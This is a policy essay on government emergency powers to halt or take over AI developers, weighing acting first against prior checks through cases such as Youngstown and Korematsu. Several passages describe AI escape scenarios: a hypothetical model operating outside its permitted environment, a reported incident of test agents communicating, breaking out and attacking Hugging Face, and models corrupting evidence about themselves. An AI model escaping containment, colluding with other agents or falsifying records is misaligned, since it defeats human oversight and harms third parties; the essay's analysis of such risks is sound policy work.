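# Emergency powers over AI developers: guarding against abuse without losing the ability to act in time

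## What AI emergency powers are and the two ways they fail

An emergency power over an AI developer is a legal power that lets a government halt or take control of an AI system once officials conclude that the system is dangerous enough. The usual targets are frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. Governments have long held similar powers in other areas. Aviation regulators can ground aircraft, and environmental regulators can close plants. Horváth's *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* compared forty constitutions and found that thirty-eight make some provision for emergencies. Emergency powers over AI are recent and sparse. Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements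 in only seven.

### From trigger to order

The trigger of an emergency power is the condition that officials must find has been met before they may use it. Korea's trigger is imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, officials can mostly act only after a serious incident. A trigger can also depend on what a model can do, whether or not it has done it yet. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers announce in advance how they will test for dangerous capabilities and which capabilities would set off a stronger response.

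Laws differ just as much on who can use emergency powers. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand a shutdown, which Perez thinks scatters authority too widely to work in a real emergency. In the EU, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The United States has no AI-specific law of this kind, though bills now before Congress would create one. When the US government wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used export controls.

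Triggering an emergency power produces an order. A halt order suspends or restricts the training, release or use of a model but leaves the company in its owners' hands. It can be as narrow as cutting off one group of customers, or broad enough to stop all work on the model, including the lab's own use of it. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a close parallel. In March 2019, within days of the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred the aircraft from flying with immediate effect, before anyone had established the cause, while Boeing's managers kept control of the company.

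A control order goes further and puts the state in charge of running a developer or its models. American law offers little authority for that. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo from the legal research institute LawAI, examines the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that was authorized until September 2025 when the memo was written. One part of the act purports to let the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the national defense. In theory, the government could use it to steer scarce chips towards companies that meet licensing conditions, or to order other companies to prioritize different work over dangerous models. LawAI thought this unlikely and noted that no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Even this use would leave a lab's managers in their jobs, so a control order would probably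 need a new statute.

### Missed emergencies and wrongful use

Perez uses the red stop button beside an escalator to explain how a stopping power can fail. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the button. He died ten days later. But anyone can press the button for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure riders. Washington's transit authority once did not advertise its buttons because it feared pranksters, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

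A government with power over AI developers can make two errors. It can fail to stop a dangerous system in time (a missed emergency), or it can use the power when there is no real danger (wrongful use).

If a government misses an emergency, it may be unable to repair the damage. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. To prevent a dangerous model from being trained, a government has to restrict very large installations. Once a copy has escaped, officials would have to restrict any small cluster able to run the model, which is much harder. The paper adds that this difference reflects present methods and could become less clear.

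Some evidence suggests that harmful AI systems often aren't stopped. Perez had two language models from rival companies code about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no stop of any kind in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. But many of these incidents are deepfakes, frauds and biased scores, which are far from catastrophic. And because the database collects harms done by AI, it would capture few of the harms done by halting it, so it can't be used to estimate how often governments act without cause.

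Wrongful use can be either a false alarm or a pretext. In a false alarm, officials honestly believe in a danger that does not exist. A pretext is a stated reason for using a power that hides the real one, such as a wish to punish a company for its politics. The order and its cost to the company may be the same in both cases. The two differ in motive, which outsiders rarely see. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) described how the June directive to Anthropic looked like a reluctant last resort from one side and like an overreaction or, worse, part of a vindictive campaign from the other.

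The two kinds still need separate names because they need different remedies. Better tests of models would reduce false alarms but would do much less about an official who is not trying to be accurate. An official may also dislike a company whose model really is dangerous. Stopping that model is not wrongful use, however petty the motive, and a safeguard that blocked the order because of the motive would produce a missed emergency.

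Governments made both errors during the Covid-19 pandemic. Houlihan and Underwood (2021) found in *Emergency Law Responses and the Covid-19 Pandemic* that some governments used the virus to justify powers outside national and international law, while others were reluctant to address it and so put public health at risk.

### Why the same safeguard acts on both failures

Safeguards against wrongful use mostly work by making the power harder to use. Nobody knows for certain whether the danger is real when the decision is made, so these safeguards hinder honest officials as well as dishonest ones.

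One safeguard is to require a court's permission. Perez gives the example of American workplace law, under which inspectors cannot shut a plant themselves, even when workers are in immediate danger. Only a federal court can order a shutdown, at the request of the Secretary of Labor. An official with a grudge and no case then has to persuade a judge who has no stake in the quarrel. But it takes time to draft the petition, find a judge, and explain a technical claim that specialists may dispute.

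Requiring a legislative vote forces the executive to make its case to people who do not all owe it loyalty, which makes it harder to use emergency powers for a personal vendetta. But members have to assemble and agree, so a vote may not come in time. Some constitutions provide for such cases. Horváth records that Denmark's allows provisional laws in an emergency when parliament cannot meet, and Iceland's allows them in cases of urgency when parliament is not in session.

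The evidentiary burden is how much proof the law requires and who must supply it. Raising it for the government rules out weak or invented cases, but it also means waiting for evidence that is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026) and that sits largely in the developer's own files. Perez adds a problem specific to AI, which is that a capable model may be able to corrupt the records officials would use to judge it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard leads regulators to neglect some risks systematically, and that calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. The paper is about ordinary regulation, where delays last years, whereas in an emergency a delay of a few days might be long enough for the damage to be done.

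The legal theorist Vermeule (2015) argues in *Optimal Abuse of Power* that a state should not try to reduce abuse to zero. On his account, the architects of the modern American administrative state believed that a government free of all abuse would act too rarely, too slowly and "too amateurishly." Safeguards against abuse take money and time, and the people who enforce them need oversight too. This is a good argument against assuming that any safeguard has no drawbacks. It leaves open how much abuse is too much, and even a little could be too much if the power extends to the most capable AI systems in the world.

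The timing of a safeguard matters a great deal. The state must satisfy a prior check, such as a court's permission or a vote, before it may act. A later check, commonly a hearing, court review or automatic expiry, applies after the state has acted. The US Clean Air Act has a version of each. The environmental regulator normally sues to restrain a danger, but if a suit is impracticable, it can issue its own order, which lasts up to sixty days.

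Checks that come after a halt order don't delay it, but they offer no protection until they take place, and sometimes not even then. After the Deepwater Horizon oil blowout of 2010, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the moratorium as too sweeping, so the department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt. According to Perez, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drillers later went bankrupt. Legislative checks can also come late. Houlihan and Underwood found that legislatures' pandemic inquiries took a long time and often came only after the emergency measures had ended. Moving a check from before the order to after it therefore lowers the risk of a missed emergency but raises the risk that a wrongful order does its damage before anyone lifts it.

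### Where speed and protection go together

A clear trigger can avoid this trade by making action both faster and harder to abuse. In chemical plants, engineers set the dangerous pressure or temperature in advance, and an automatic system brings the plant to a safe state when a sensor reads past it. Nobody has to argue about the threshold during the accident, and a manager cannot easily invent a reading. For AI, a published threshold would spare an honest official a long dispute about what counts as dangerous. An official who acted below the threshold, or against only one company when its rivals' models had also crossed it, would have to explain why. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, appeals to this principle of treating like cases alike.

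Preparation helps in the same way. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, alarms sounded but control room staff misread them, and a gas release killed four workers. A regulator whose staff can understand an evaluation report the night it arrives will act sooner on a sound report and spot a flawed one faster. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI say they want governments to build this capacity now, before they know which risks will materialise. The Boston escalator is a small example of preparation working. After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign about the stop buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

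These gains are limited, however, because a threshold covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw. An assistant that drifts out of bounds one reasonable step at a time may never cross it. Many AI laws also leave the company to judge whether its own system has met the threshold. Even with preparation, officials will have to decide some cases while the facts are still in dispute.

### A Friday evening

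In a hypothetical case of this kind, an outside evaluator reports to the government on a Friday evening that a model in internal use at a leading lab has acted for two days outside its permitted environment (the computers and accounts the lab allows it to use). The lab disputes the report, and its chief executive is a public critic of the president.

All of this fits a real emergency. In two days a capable model could copy itself to outside servers or leave behind instructions that survive a shutdown. A lab that has invested heavily in the model has a strong reason to play the report down. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, where 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and, by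 Perez's account, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that the escaped model had not yet been released, so a model can do harm outside the lab before it goes on sale.

The same facts could also serve as a convenient excuse. "Outside its permitted environment" could equally describe a model that wrote files to the wrong server because an engineer had set a permission badly, and the evaluator has reported no damage after two days. The lab's denial settles nothing, because a dishonest lab would deny an accurate report just as firmly. The chief executive's politics are not evidence about the model, but they do give the president's officials a reason to welcome the report. An official who wanted to punish the lab could send the same letter that night as one who sincerely feared the model. The government might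 be able to tell the two cases apart from the lab's logs, but the lab holds them, and reading them takes time that the government may not have.

Views on such cases fall roughly into three camps. Some people would stop the model that night on the evaluator's word and let courts and legislators review the order afterwards. Others would bar the state from intervening until a judge, a legislature or another independent body agrees that the danger is real. A third camp would issue a provisional order, which halts the model immediately on limited evidence but lapses unless the government justifies it within a fixed time.

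## The case for acting first and reviewing afterwards

People who would stop the model that Friday night can draw on Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70* (1788), an essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton argued that good government needs "energy" in the executive to protect the country from attack, administer the laws steadily and secure liberty. He thought this energy depends first on giving the power to one person, rather than having a council share it, as many Americans then wanted. One person decides faster and keeps secrets better than a group, he argued, and quarrels inside the executive could block vital measures "in the most critical emergencies of the state."

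Hamilton also thought a single executive was safer than a council. Council members can blame one another for a bad decision, so the public cannot tell whom to remove. A single official is easier to watch and cannot pool influence with colleagues the way Rome's ten decemvirs did.

Applied to AI, this reasoning favours giving the power to halt a model to one named official, whom the public could blame for a wrongful order or for doing nothing. Korea's law does badly by that standard because it gives the power to the head of every central agency. But Hamilton was attacking councils inside the executive, and he does not argue against review by courts in his essay. He wanted a large legislature and thought that quick decisions there did more harm than good, because disagreement makes members deliberate and restrains the majority. His point about blame also assumes that the public can see what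 the official did and why, which is harder under the secrecy he counts among the virtues of a single executive. If the evidence against a model is confidential, voters may not learn for years whether the order was justified.

### Deference in emergencies

The best-known modern defence of this view came out of the argument over American counterterrorism after September 11, 2001. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Posner and Vermeule argued that government should have wide latitude in an emergency and that judges should not second-guess its security policy. The book opens by describing what usually happens: "the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer." Posner and Vermeule defended this pattern, which many scholars deplored. Louis Fisher, a specialist on presidential war powers who disputed other parts of the book, thought the description largely accurate (*Online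 Symposium*, 2007).

Their defence has two parts. The first is that security and liberty trade off against each other. Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, describes this trade-off as a frontier. Some policies are so poor that a better one would improve both security and liberty. Once a government has made all such improvements, it is on the frontier, where more of one means less of the other. So the thesis does not imply that every loss of liberty increases security.

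The second part is that the executive can respond to an emergency better than courts or legislatures can, so they should defer to it more than in normal times. Posner and Vermeule's *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) describes one way to do this, in which a court first asks whether an emergency exists and, if it does, upholds any action that has a rational basis. The extra deference lets the executive act quickly and decisively. Posner and Vermeule also think that emergencies are too novel for historical analogies to help much, which weakens a judge's usual method of reasoning from past cases. An introduction to the book on the law blog Opinio Juris (2007) explains that the argument compares institutions, so critics would have to show that courts would do better, not just that governments make mistakes.

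This comparison favours the executive less clearly for AI than for terrorism. A government fighting terrorists has intelligence services that collect information no judge has. The best evidence about a frontier model is usually in the developer's files or with an outside evaluator, so on the Friday evening an official and a judge would start from the same report. A government that tested models itself could know more than the court. Until governments do that testing, the executive's speed is a better reason than its knowledge for letting it act first.

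The need for speed justifies letting officials act before a court has ruled, but it doesn't justify the deference Posner and Vermeule also want from courts a month later, when the model is off and there is time to question experts. If judges still accept any rational basis at that point, they will catch few pretexts, because an official with a grudge can nearly always find a plausible technical reason. *Manufactured Emergencies*, a *Yale Law Journal* essay, proposes that courts stop deferring whenever there is reason to believe that officials have invented or grossly exaggerated an emergency. Officials could still act before a court has ruled under this proposal.

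A few writers have applied the case for executive power to AI and taken it further. *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 essay in The New Republic, urged the president to declare a national emergency and take "just enough control" of AI companies. The proposed control was fairly mild. Non-voting directors paid by the government would sit on company boards, read every document about AI development and report to the president, who would pass the reports to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless the executive renewed it. During the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry without Congress's approval. The essay argued that this precedent did not apply, because steel could not threaten the existence of the state. It added that in a true emergency the president could ignore a contrary ruling,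 which would remove review afterwards as well.

### Which harms are irreversible

The argument specific to AI is that some of the harms AI could do are irreversible. A dangerous system may spread or improve itself while a court hears the case, whereas a wrongful halt can be undone. So officials who are unsure should lean towards halting. This argument does not depend on any general theory of the presidency.

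The fullest account of what might be irreversible is *The Closing Window*, which Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in August 2026. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that thinks AI development, on its present course, is likely to end in human extinction. The paper starts from a plan for restraining AI in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that weakens the ban, and let one another check compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett then lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to carry out such a plan, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

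| What fails | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Governments cannot track existing chips; governments cannot track new production | Developers or states evade monitoring |
| Limits on training | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI need less training | Developers train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | |
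| Containment of dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases or steals one; an autonomous one gets loose | | |
| Political will | | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; deterrence is weak |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the reasons for the worst ones are fairly concrete. Developers normally train a frontier model as many copies on many chips and save versions along the way. The weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) are easy to copy, since even those of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Nobody can prove to an outsider that every copy is gone, so a government that ordered a lab to delete a dangerous model could not be sure the danger was gone.

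Improving algorithms are a slower problem. By various estimates, they cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three to sixty each year. If training time stayed the same, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years at the low end of that range, and less than one at the high end. The range is too wide to plan around, but even the low figure means that a fixed limit on training compute will not keep a given capability out of reach for long.

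Barnett adds that none of these routes has a visible point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early to prepare. They should track chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. He says explicitly that these measures are not a halt.

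His paper therefore supports a lightly checked executive less than it might seem to. If the best time to stop a dangerous model is before anyone has trained it, the state can often decide earlier and with less hurry, and a legislature can set the limit in advance. The lack of a visible threshold is a reason not to wait for proof, but it also means that an official who orders a halt cannot show that the lab had crossed a line. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" models is also broad. It includes models that could be modified to help build other dangerous models, so a law that copied it would give an official with a grudge plenty of grounds for acting against a lab.

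### Stopping a system before it spreads

Delay does the most damage once a dangerous model exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), another MIRI paper, lists what a government could do in such an emergency. If the system is confined to data centres, shutting it down is relatively simple. If it has escaped, officials first have to find the machines it is running on, perhaps by tracing internet addresses. They also have to slow its spread, for example by having cloud providers, financial services and online job sites check who their customers are. Power grids and stock markets would need circuit breakers to stop one failure from setting off others.

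If copies are running on personal computers, the options become desperate. The paper suggests research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and deploying cyber weapons. It says it is unclear whether any of these would work. *The Closing Window* notes that some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses.

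The best argument for acting first is that a halt order is likely to work and causes little disruption while the system is still in a known building, but the evidence of danger is also weakest then. By the time the evidence is overwhelming, the state may have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off a region's electricity.

But none of these papers measures how quickly a system would get from one stage to the other. It could take hours or months, and the case for skipping a judge depends on which. The July escape of OpenAI's agents shows that systems under test can get out, though Hugging Face stopped that intrusion. Even a fast order can come too late. In the Friday case, the model had already been outside its permitted environment for two days, and a letter to the lab does nothing about copies on someone else's servers. Legal authority would not give the government a plan, either.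 Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, still list a suitable emergency response plan among their open research questions.

### Whether a wrongful halt can be undone

In one sense a halt order is easy to reverse, because the lab still has the model's weights and can switch the model back on when the government withdraws the order. If that happens within a few days, most customers will have lost a few days' service.

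Longer halts do lasting harm. When the US government stopped deepwater drilling in 2010, companies moved rigs out of the Gulf of Mexico without waiting for the courts. A frontier lab could similarly lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and a later ruling would not restore its lead. People who would have benefited from the model lose too. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis accept that restrictions would delay some benefits of AI, and that their measures would significantly expand governmental authority. If the government halts a lab whose chief executive has criticised the president, some executives at other labs will also keep quiet, and may continue to do so after a court has lifted the order.

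Control orders are harder still to undo. Officials who run a lab have access to its models, and nobody can prove afterwards that every copy is gone, whether the state or the company held it. Barnett and Scher strongly advocate halting AI, yet they rate the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as medium under an internationally agreed halt. They rate it as high under a project in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and dominate it. So the claim that the state can undo its mistakes is sound for a halt of a few days, doubtful for one of several months, and mostly wrong for a takeover of a lab.

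### How far to lean towards halting

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the chance that a system is dangerous, *M* the cost of missing a real emergency and *W* the cost of a wrongful halt. Halting is better than doing nothing when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*.

If a missed emergency is a thousand times as harmful as a wrongful halt, officials should halt whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%.

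Under that rule, officials acting at the 0.1% mark would halt 999 safe systems for every dangerous one, and costs that look small for one company would add up over hundreds of orders. Almost any frontier lab might exceed such a low threshold on some day of the year, so officials could choose which lab to stop.

The inequality also compares the wrong things. The dispute is about whether to halt at once or to satisfy a prior check first, and that depends on two more quantities. Let *q* be the chance that a real danger becomes irreversible during the delay, and *r* the chance that the check would block a wrongful order. Leaving aside the possibility that a judge wrongly refuses a sound order, acting first is better when

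*pqM* > (1 − *p*)*rW*.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous, and checking first would block half of all wrongful orders. If a missed emergency is a thousand times as bad as a wrongful halt, the state should act first when the delay would carry at least about a 1% chance of disaster if the system is dangerous. If a missed emergency is only twenty times as bad, because a president could also use the power to break opponents, that chance has to reach about 48%. The numbers are invented, but people who agree on the facts about a model could still disagree completely about whether to act first, because they differ on how bad a missed emergency (*M*) and a wrongful halt (*W*) would be.

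Vermeule's own work gives a reason not to consider *M* alone. *Recess Appointments and Precautionary Constitutionalism* criticises judges who concentrate on one danger, the expansion of presidential power, and overlook the risks their precautions create. The same criticism applies to officials who think only about dangerous AI and ignore the harm their own powers might do.

### Panic, permanence and inaction

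Critics have long objected that frightened governments make bad decisions. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule agree that officials panic, but say they found little evidence that constitutions or other laws can control fear. In a 2004 reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, they add that what looks like panic may be a sensible response to learning that a threat is larger than people thought. These are good replies to the claim that judges will stay calm when everyone else is afraid. They don't address pretext, because an official can exploit other people's fear without being afraid. They are also weaker against safeguards that don't depend on anyone staying calm during the crisis, such as an expiry date written into the law years earlier.

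A related worry is that emergency measures fall on people with little political power. Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, answer that this is no more likely in emergencies than at other times, and that courts are less able to correct it during emergencies. The worry is weaker for AI because frontier developers can afford lobbyists and lawyers. But a disliked company could still lack allies if its rivals stood to gain from an emergency order against it.

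Another objection is that emergency powers work like a ratchet, growing in each crisis and never fully shrinking back. Posner and Vermeule reply that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and they point out that individual rights may have grown too. Even *Foolish Deference*, the Brennan Center's critical review of their book, calls their arguments on panic, minorities and the ratchet cogent.

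Yet their own account of the years after 2001 is not very reassuring. Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *Online Symposium*, wrote that the attacks had permanently enlarged executive power, at least until conditions changed dramatically again, and that in the broad sense the emergency "never ends". They did not consider this a ratchet, because the threat was lasting too. They also observed that a statute letting the president declare emergencies enlarges presidential power for as long as it is in force, however short each emergency is. These points all apply to AI. Dangerous capabilities will remain once developers know how to build them, and so will the reason for the power. A state that used a control order to acquire the most capable models would also have a new means of resisting anyone who tried to take the power back, which is the kind of mechanism Posner and Vermeule said was missing.

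They rely on elections, political competition and some public scrutiny of the government to protect against abuse. They dismiss comparisons with Weimar Germany, where repeated use of emergency powers preceded dictatorship, arguing that Weimar was a shaky new democracy. Their argument is reasonable for a short halt order in a country where elections and the press are healthy, but much less reassuring if the executive could use the AI it had seized to weaken both.

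The case for acting first is weakest against the objection that an executive may not act at all. Pozen and Scheppele (2020), in *Executive Underreach, in Pandemics and Otherwise*, describe national executives who do far too little about a real threat, with Covid-19 as their main example. Removing checks lets a president move quickly but gives a reluctant one no reason to act. A president who is counting on AI for economic growth, or whose allies have invested in the lab, may prefer to believe the lab's denial. *The Closing Window* predicts that companies will gain political influence and society will grow more dependent on AI, and both would make such reluctance more common. Judicial deference would not help, since a court that defers to a president's decision to act has no obvious reason to question a decision to wait. Hamilton would have relied on the public to blame the official responsible,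 but the public may not hear about the evaluator's report until the damage is done. A legal duty to respond to such a report within a fixed time would address the problem more directly, as would giving a second body the power to order a halt.

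## The case for requiring checks before the state acts

People who want a judge or a legislature to agree before the state acts worry more about a president who is eager to use emergency powers than one who is reluctant. In the Friday case, they would ask who decides whether the evaluator's report describes an emergency. If the president decides, the trigger would do little to stop the president from using those powers against a lab run by a critic.

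Justice Robert Jackson, who had earlier been Roosevelt's attorney general, gave the classic statement of this worry in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). He wrote that the founders knew that emergencies "afford a ready pretext for usurpation" and probably suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He thought such powers were compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controlled them.

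The argument has two further premises. The first is that review afterwards comes too late, because a court can return a lab to its owners but cannot recall copies of its models. The second is that power over a leading AI developer is valuable enough that a president might lie to get it. A president gains nothing by grounding an aircraft, but taking over a frontier lab provides systems that can write software, find security flaws and do research. Some people fear that a small group could use these systems to seize power. A president gains less by halting a lab, though doing so can still silence a critic or help a friendly rival. The premises therefore support stricter checks on control orders than on halt orders.

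### Truman and the steel mills

In late 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on a new contract. President Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, and the union put off its strike. In March 1952 the board recommended terms, which the union accepted but the companies rejected. The union then called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

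A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He said that nearly all weapons needed steel, so a stoppage would endanger the troops. This was a mild control order because the companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government.

The companies sued. On 30 April a district court ordered the government to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 and 13 May, and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June. By then the government had held the mills for 55 days, 33 of them after a judge first ruled against it. Truman had written to Congress the morning after the seizure and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

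The justices ruled that Truman lacked the power because Congress had not given it to him, not that he had invented the danger. The government had argued that one of the existing procedures for seizing property was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". But Truman could also have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to seek a court order delaying the strike for up to eighty days. According to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Congress had passed that act over his veto and many people saw it as anti-labour. The government replied that the wage board had already won a delay of 99 days. Still, Truman may have acted as much for political reasons as for lack of time.

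Jackson's opinion, which presidents and judges still cite, sorts presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress has said:

1. Congress has authorised the act. The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the act has a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. This is a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
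3. The act goes against the express or implied will of Congress. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had laid down other procedures.

If an AI statute required a court's permission before the government took over a lab, a president who went ahead without it would be in the third category, so the requirement would strengthen the lab's case even if the president ignored it. If the statute instead let the president halt any model he considered dangerous, he would be in the first category, and judges would start by presuming that he had acted lawfully. Supporters of prior checks therefore have reason to fear a loosely worded emergency law more than no law at all. Justice Douglas warned in the same case that although a kindly president had used seizure to raise wages, a later one might use the same power to hold wages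 down and curb unions.

*Youngstown* supports prior checks less directly than its admirers suggest. The Supreme Court ruled after the government had seized the steel mills, and the companies got them back. But the case took eight weeks even though it moved fast, and that delay matters more for a lab whose models can be copied than for a steel mill. Two of the six justices in the majority also left room for presidents to act alone. Justice Clark thought that where Congress had set no procedure, the president's power depended on how grave the situation was, and Justice Burton distinguished a strike from an imminent invasion or attack. A model copying itself onto outside servers might look more like an attack than a strike.

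### What the government kept from the Supreme Court

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed an order that led to a military curfew on people of Japanese descent on the West Coast. The government then forced more than 100,000 of them, mostly American citizens, into internment camps. According to *Supreme Court Errors That Persist*, Congress passed a law backing Roosevelt's order within a month, and in 1943 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the curfew. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Court also upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave his home. The justices deferred to the military's claim that it could not quickly separate loyal people from disloyal ones.

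The government had good reason to doubt that claim. Neal Katyal, then the acting Solicitor General, whose office argues the government's cases before the Supreme Court, admitted this in 2011 in *Confession of Error*. He explained that naval intelligence had found in the Ringle Report that only a small percentage of Japanese Americans might be a threat, and that the most dangerous were already known or in custody. His wartime predecessor knew of the report and did not tell the Court, although Justice Department lawyers warned that silence "might approximate the suppression of evidence". He also did not tell the justices that the FBI and the communications regulator had discredited claims that Japanese Americans were sending radio signals to enemy submarines. Courts took nearly half a century to overturn the convictions.

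Courts can also make mistakes when nobody intends to mislead them. An article on the legal site Just Security describes a 2003 case on whether the government could deny bail to immigrants facing deportation. The Solicitor General's office gave the Supreme Court a wrong figure for how long people who appealed were detained, and the Court relied on it when it upheld the policy. The office corrected the figure thirteen years later.

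Supporters of prior checks often cite *Korematsu*, which is a good warning against deference but does not show that asking a judge first would have helped. A judge asked for permission in February 1942 would have heard the same false claims and very probably agreed, and Congress approved the policy almost at once. The chance that a check blocks a wrongful order, *r* in the inequality for deciding whether to act first, would have been close to zero.

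A prior check is therefore worth the delay only if the people deciding can see evidence that the government did not select. For an AI model, that would mean the evaluator's full results, the lab's logs and any record of dissent inside the government. A lab could more easily supply some of this than the interned families could, because it holds its own records and can afford lawyers. But if officials say the decisive evidence is classified, the judge must again rely on their honesty.

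### Emergencies that Congress rarely ends

The record of the National Emergencies Act, the general US law on declaring emergencies, is the best evidence that legislative checks applied after the state acts can fail. Congress passed the act in 1976 to control emergency powers scattered across many statutes. As The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, the act requires the president to announce an emergency publicly, ends the emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and gives Congress a way to overturn it. Other laws set out which powers the president then gets. The act does not define an emergency, so the president decides what counts as one.

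Presidents have renewed many emergencies year after year. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows that about 30 of the 65 emergencies declared between November 1979 and May 2020 were still in force as of June 2026. The oldest, which froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis, was 46 years old. The Preamble counts 48 emergencies in force, including those declared later.

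Congress ended just one of those 65, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023, three years after President Trump declared it. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 undermined that procedure. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. In practice, Congress needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency that the president wants to continue.

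The yearly expiry date has also been a weak check, because the person who decides whether to renew an emergency is the one who benefits from renewal. One of the Iran emergencies lapsed for two months in 2018, but only because officials had issued the previous year's renewal early and missed the deadline for the next.

However, all but six of the 65 declarations involved a law on international economic powers, which presidents mostly use to impose sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals. Freezing warlords' assets for years threatens American liberty much less than taking over an American company for years would. Congress may also have let many emergencies continue because it approved of them.

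Presidents can put old emergencies to new uses. President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign hacking in 2015, and President Biden amended it in 2023 through his executive order on AI. Presidents have also become quicker to declare emergencies. A New York Times analysis, which beSpacific reposted as *How Trump Used 10 Emergency Declarations to Justify Hundreds of Actions*, found that presidents declared an average of about seven per four-year term between 1981 and the start of Trump's second term in 2025. Trump had already passed that average in his second term, and experts told the newspaper that some of his declarations did not concern true emergencies.

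An AI law could avoid some of these faults by making an order lapse unless Congress or a court approves it, rather than letting the president renew it. Supporters of prior checks would go further and require approval at the start, when the president still needs others to agree before he can act. Once the government has taken over a lab, Congress has to win a fight just to undo the takeover.

### Free-market and civil-liberties critics

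Free-market writers have objected to loose powers over AI under presidents of both parties. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a 2025 brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Ashley Mehra argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act by using it to make AI developers report on their training and testing. She argued that Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defence, not to collect information about a technology that might become dangerous.

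Mehra gave three earlier examples of presidents stretching the act. Trump used it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and Biden used it to plan for future pandemics and to speed up the production of baby formula. These examples are useful partly because none of them was sinister. Well-meaning presidents under pressure use whatever power is available, and each use makes the next one look more normal.

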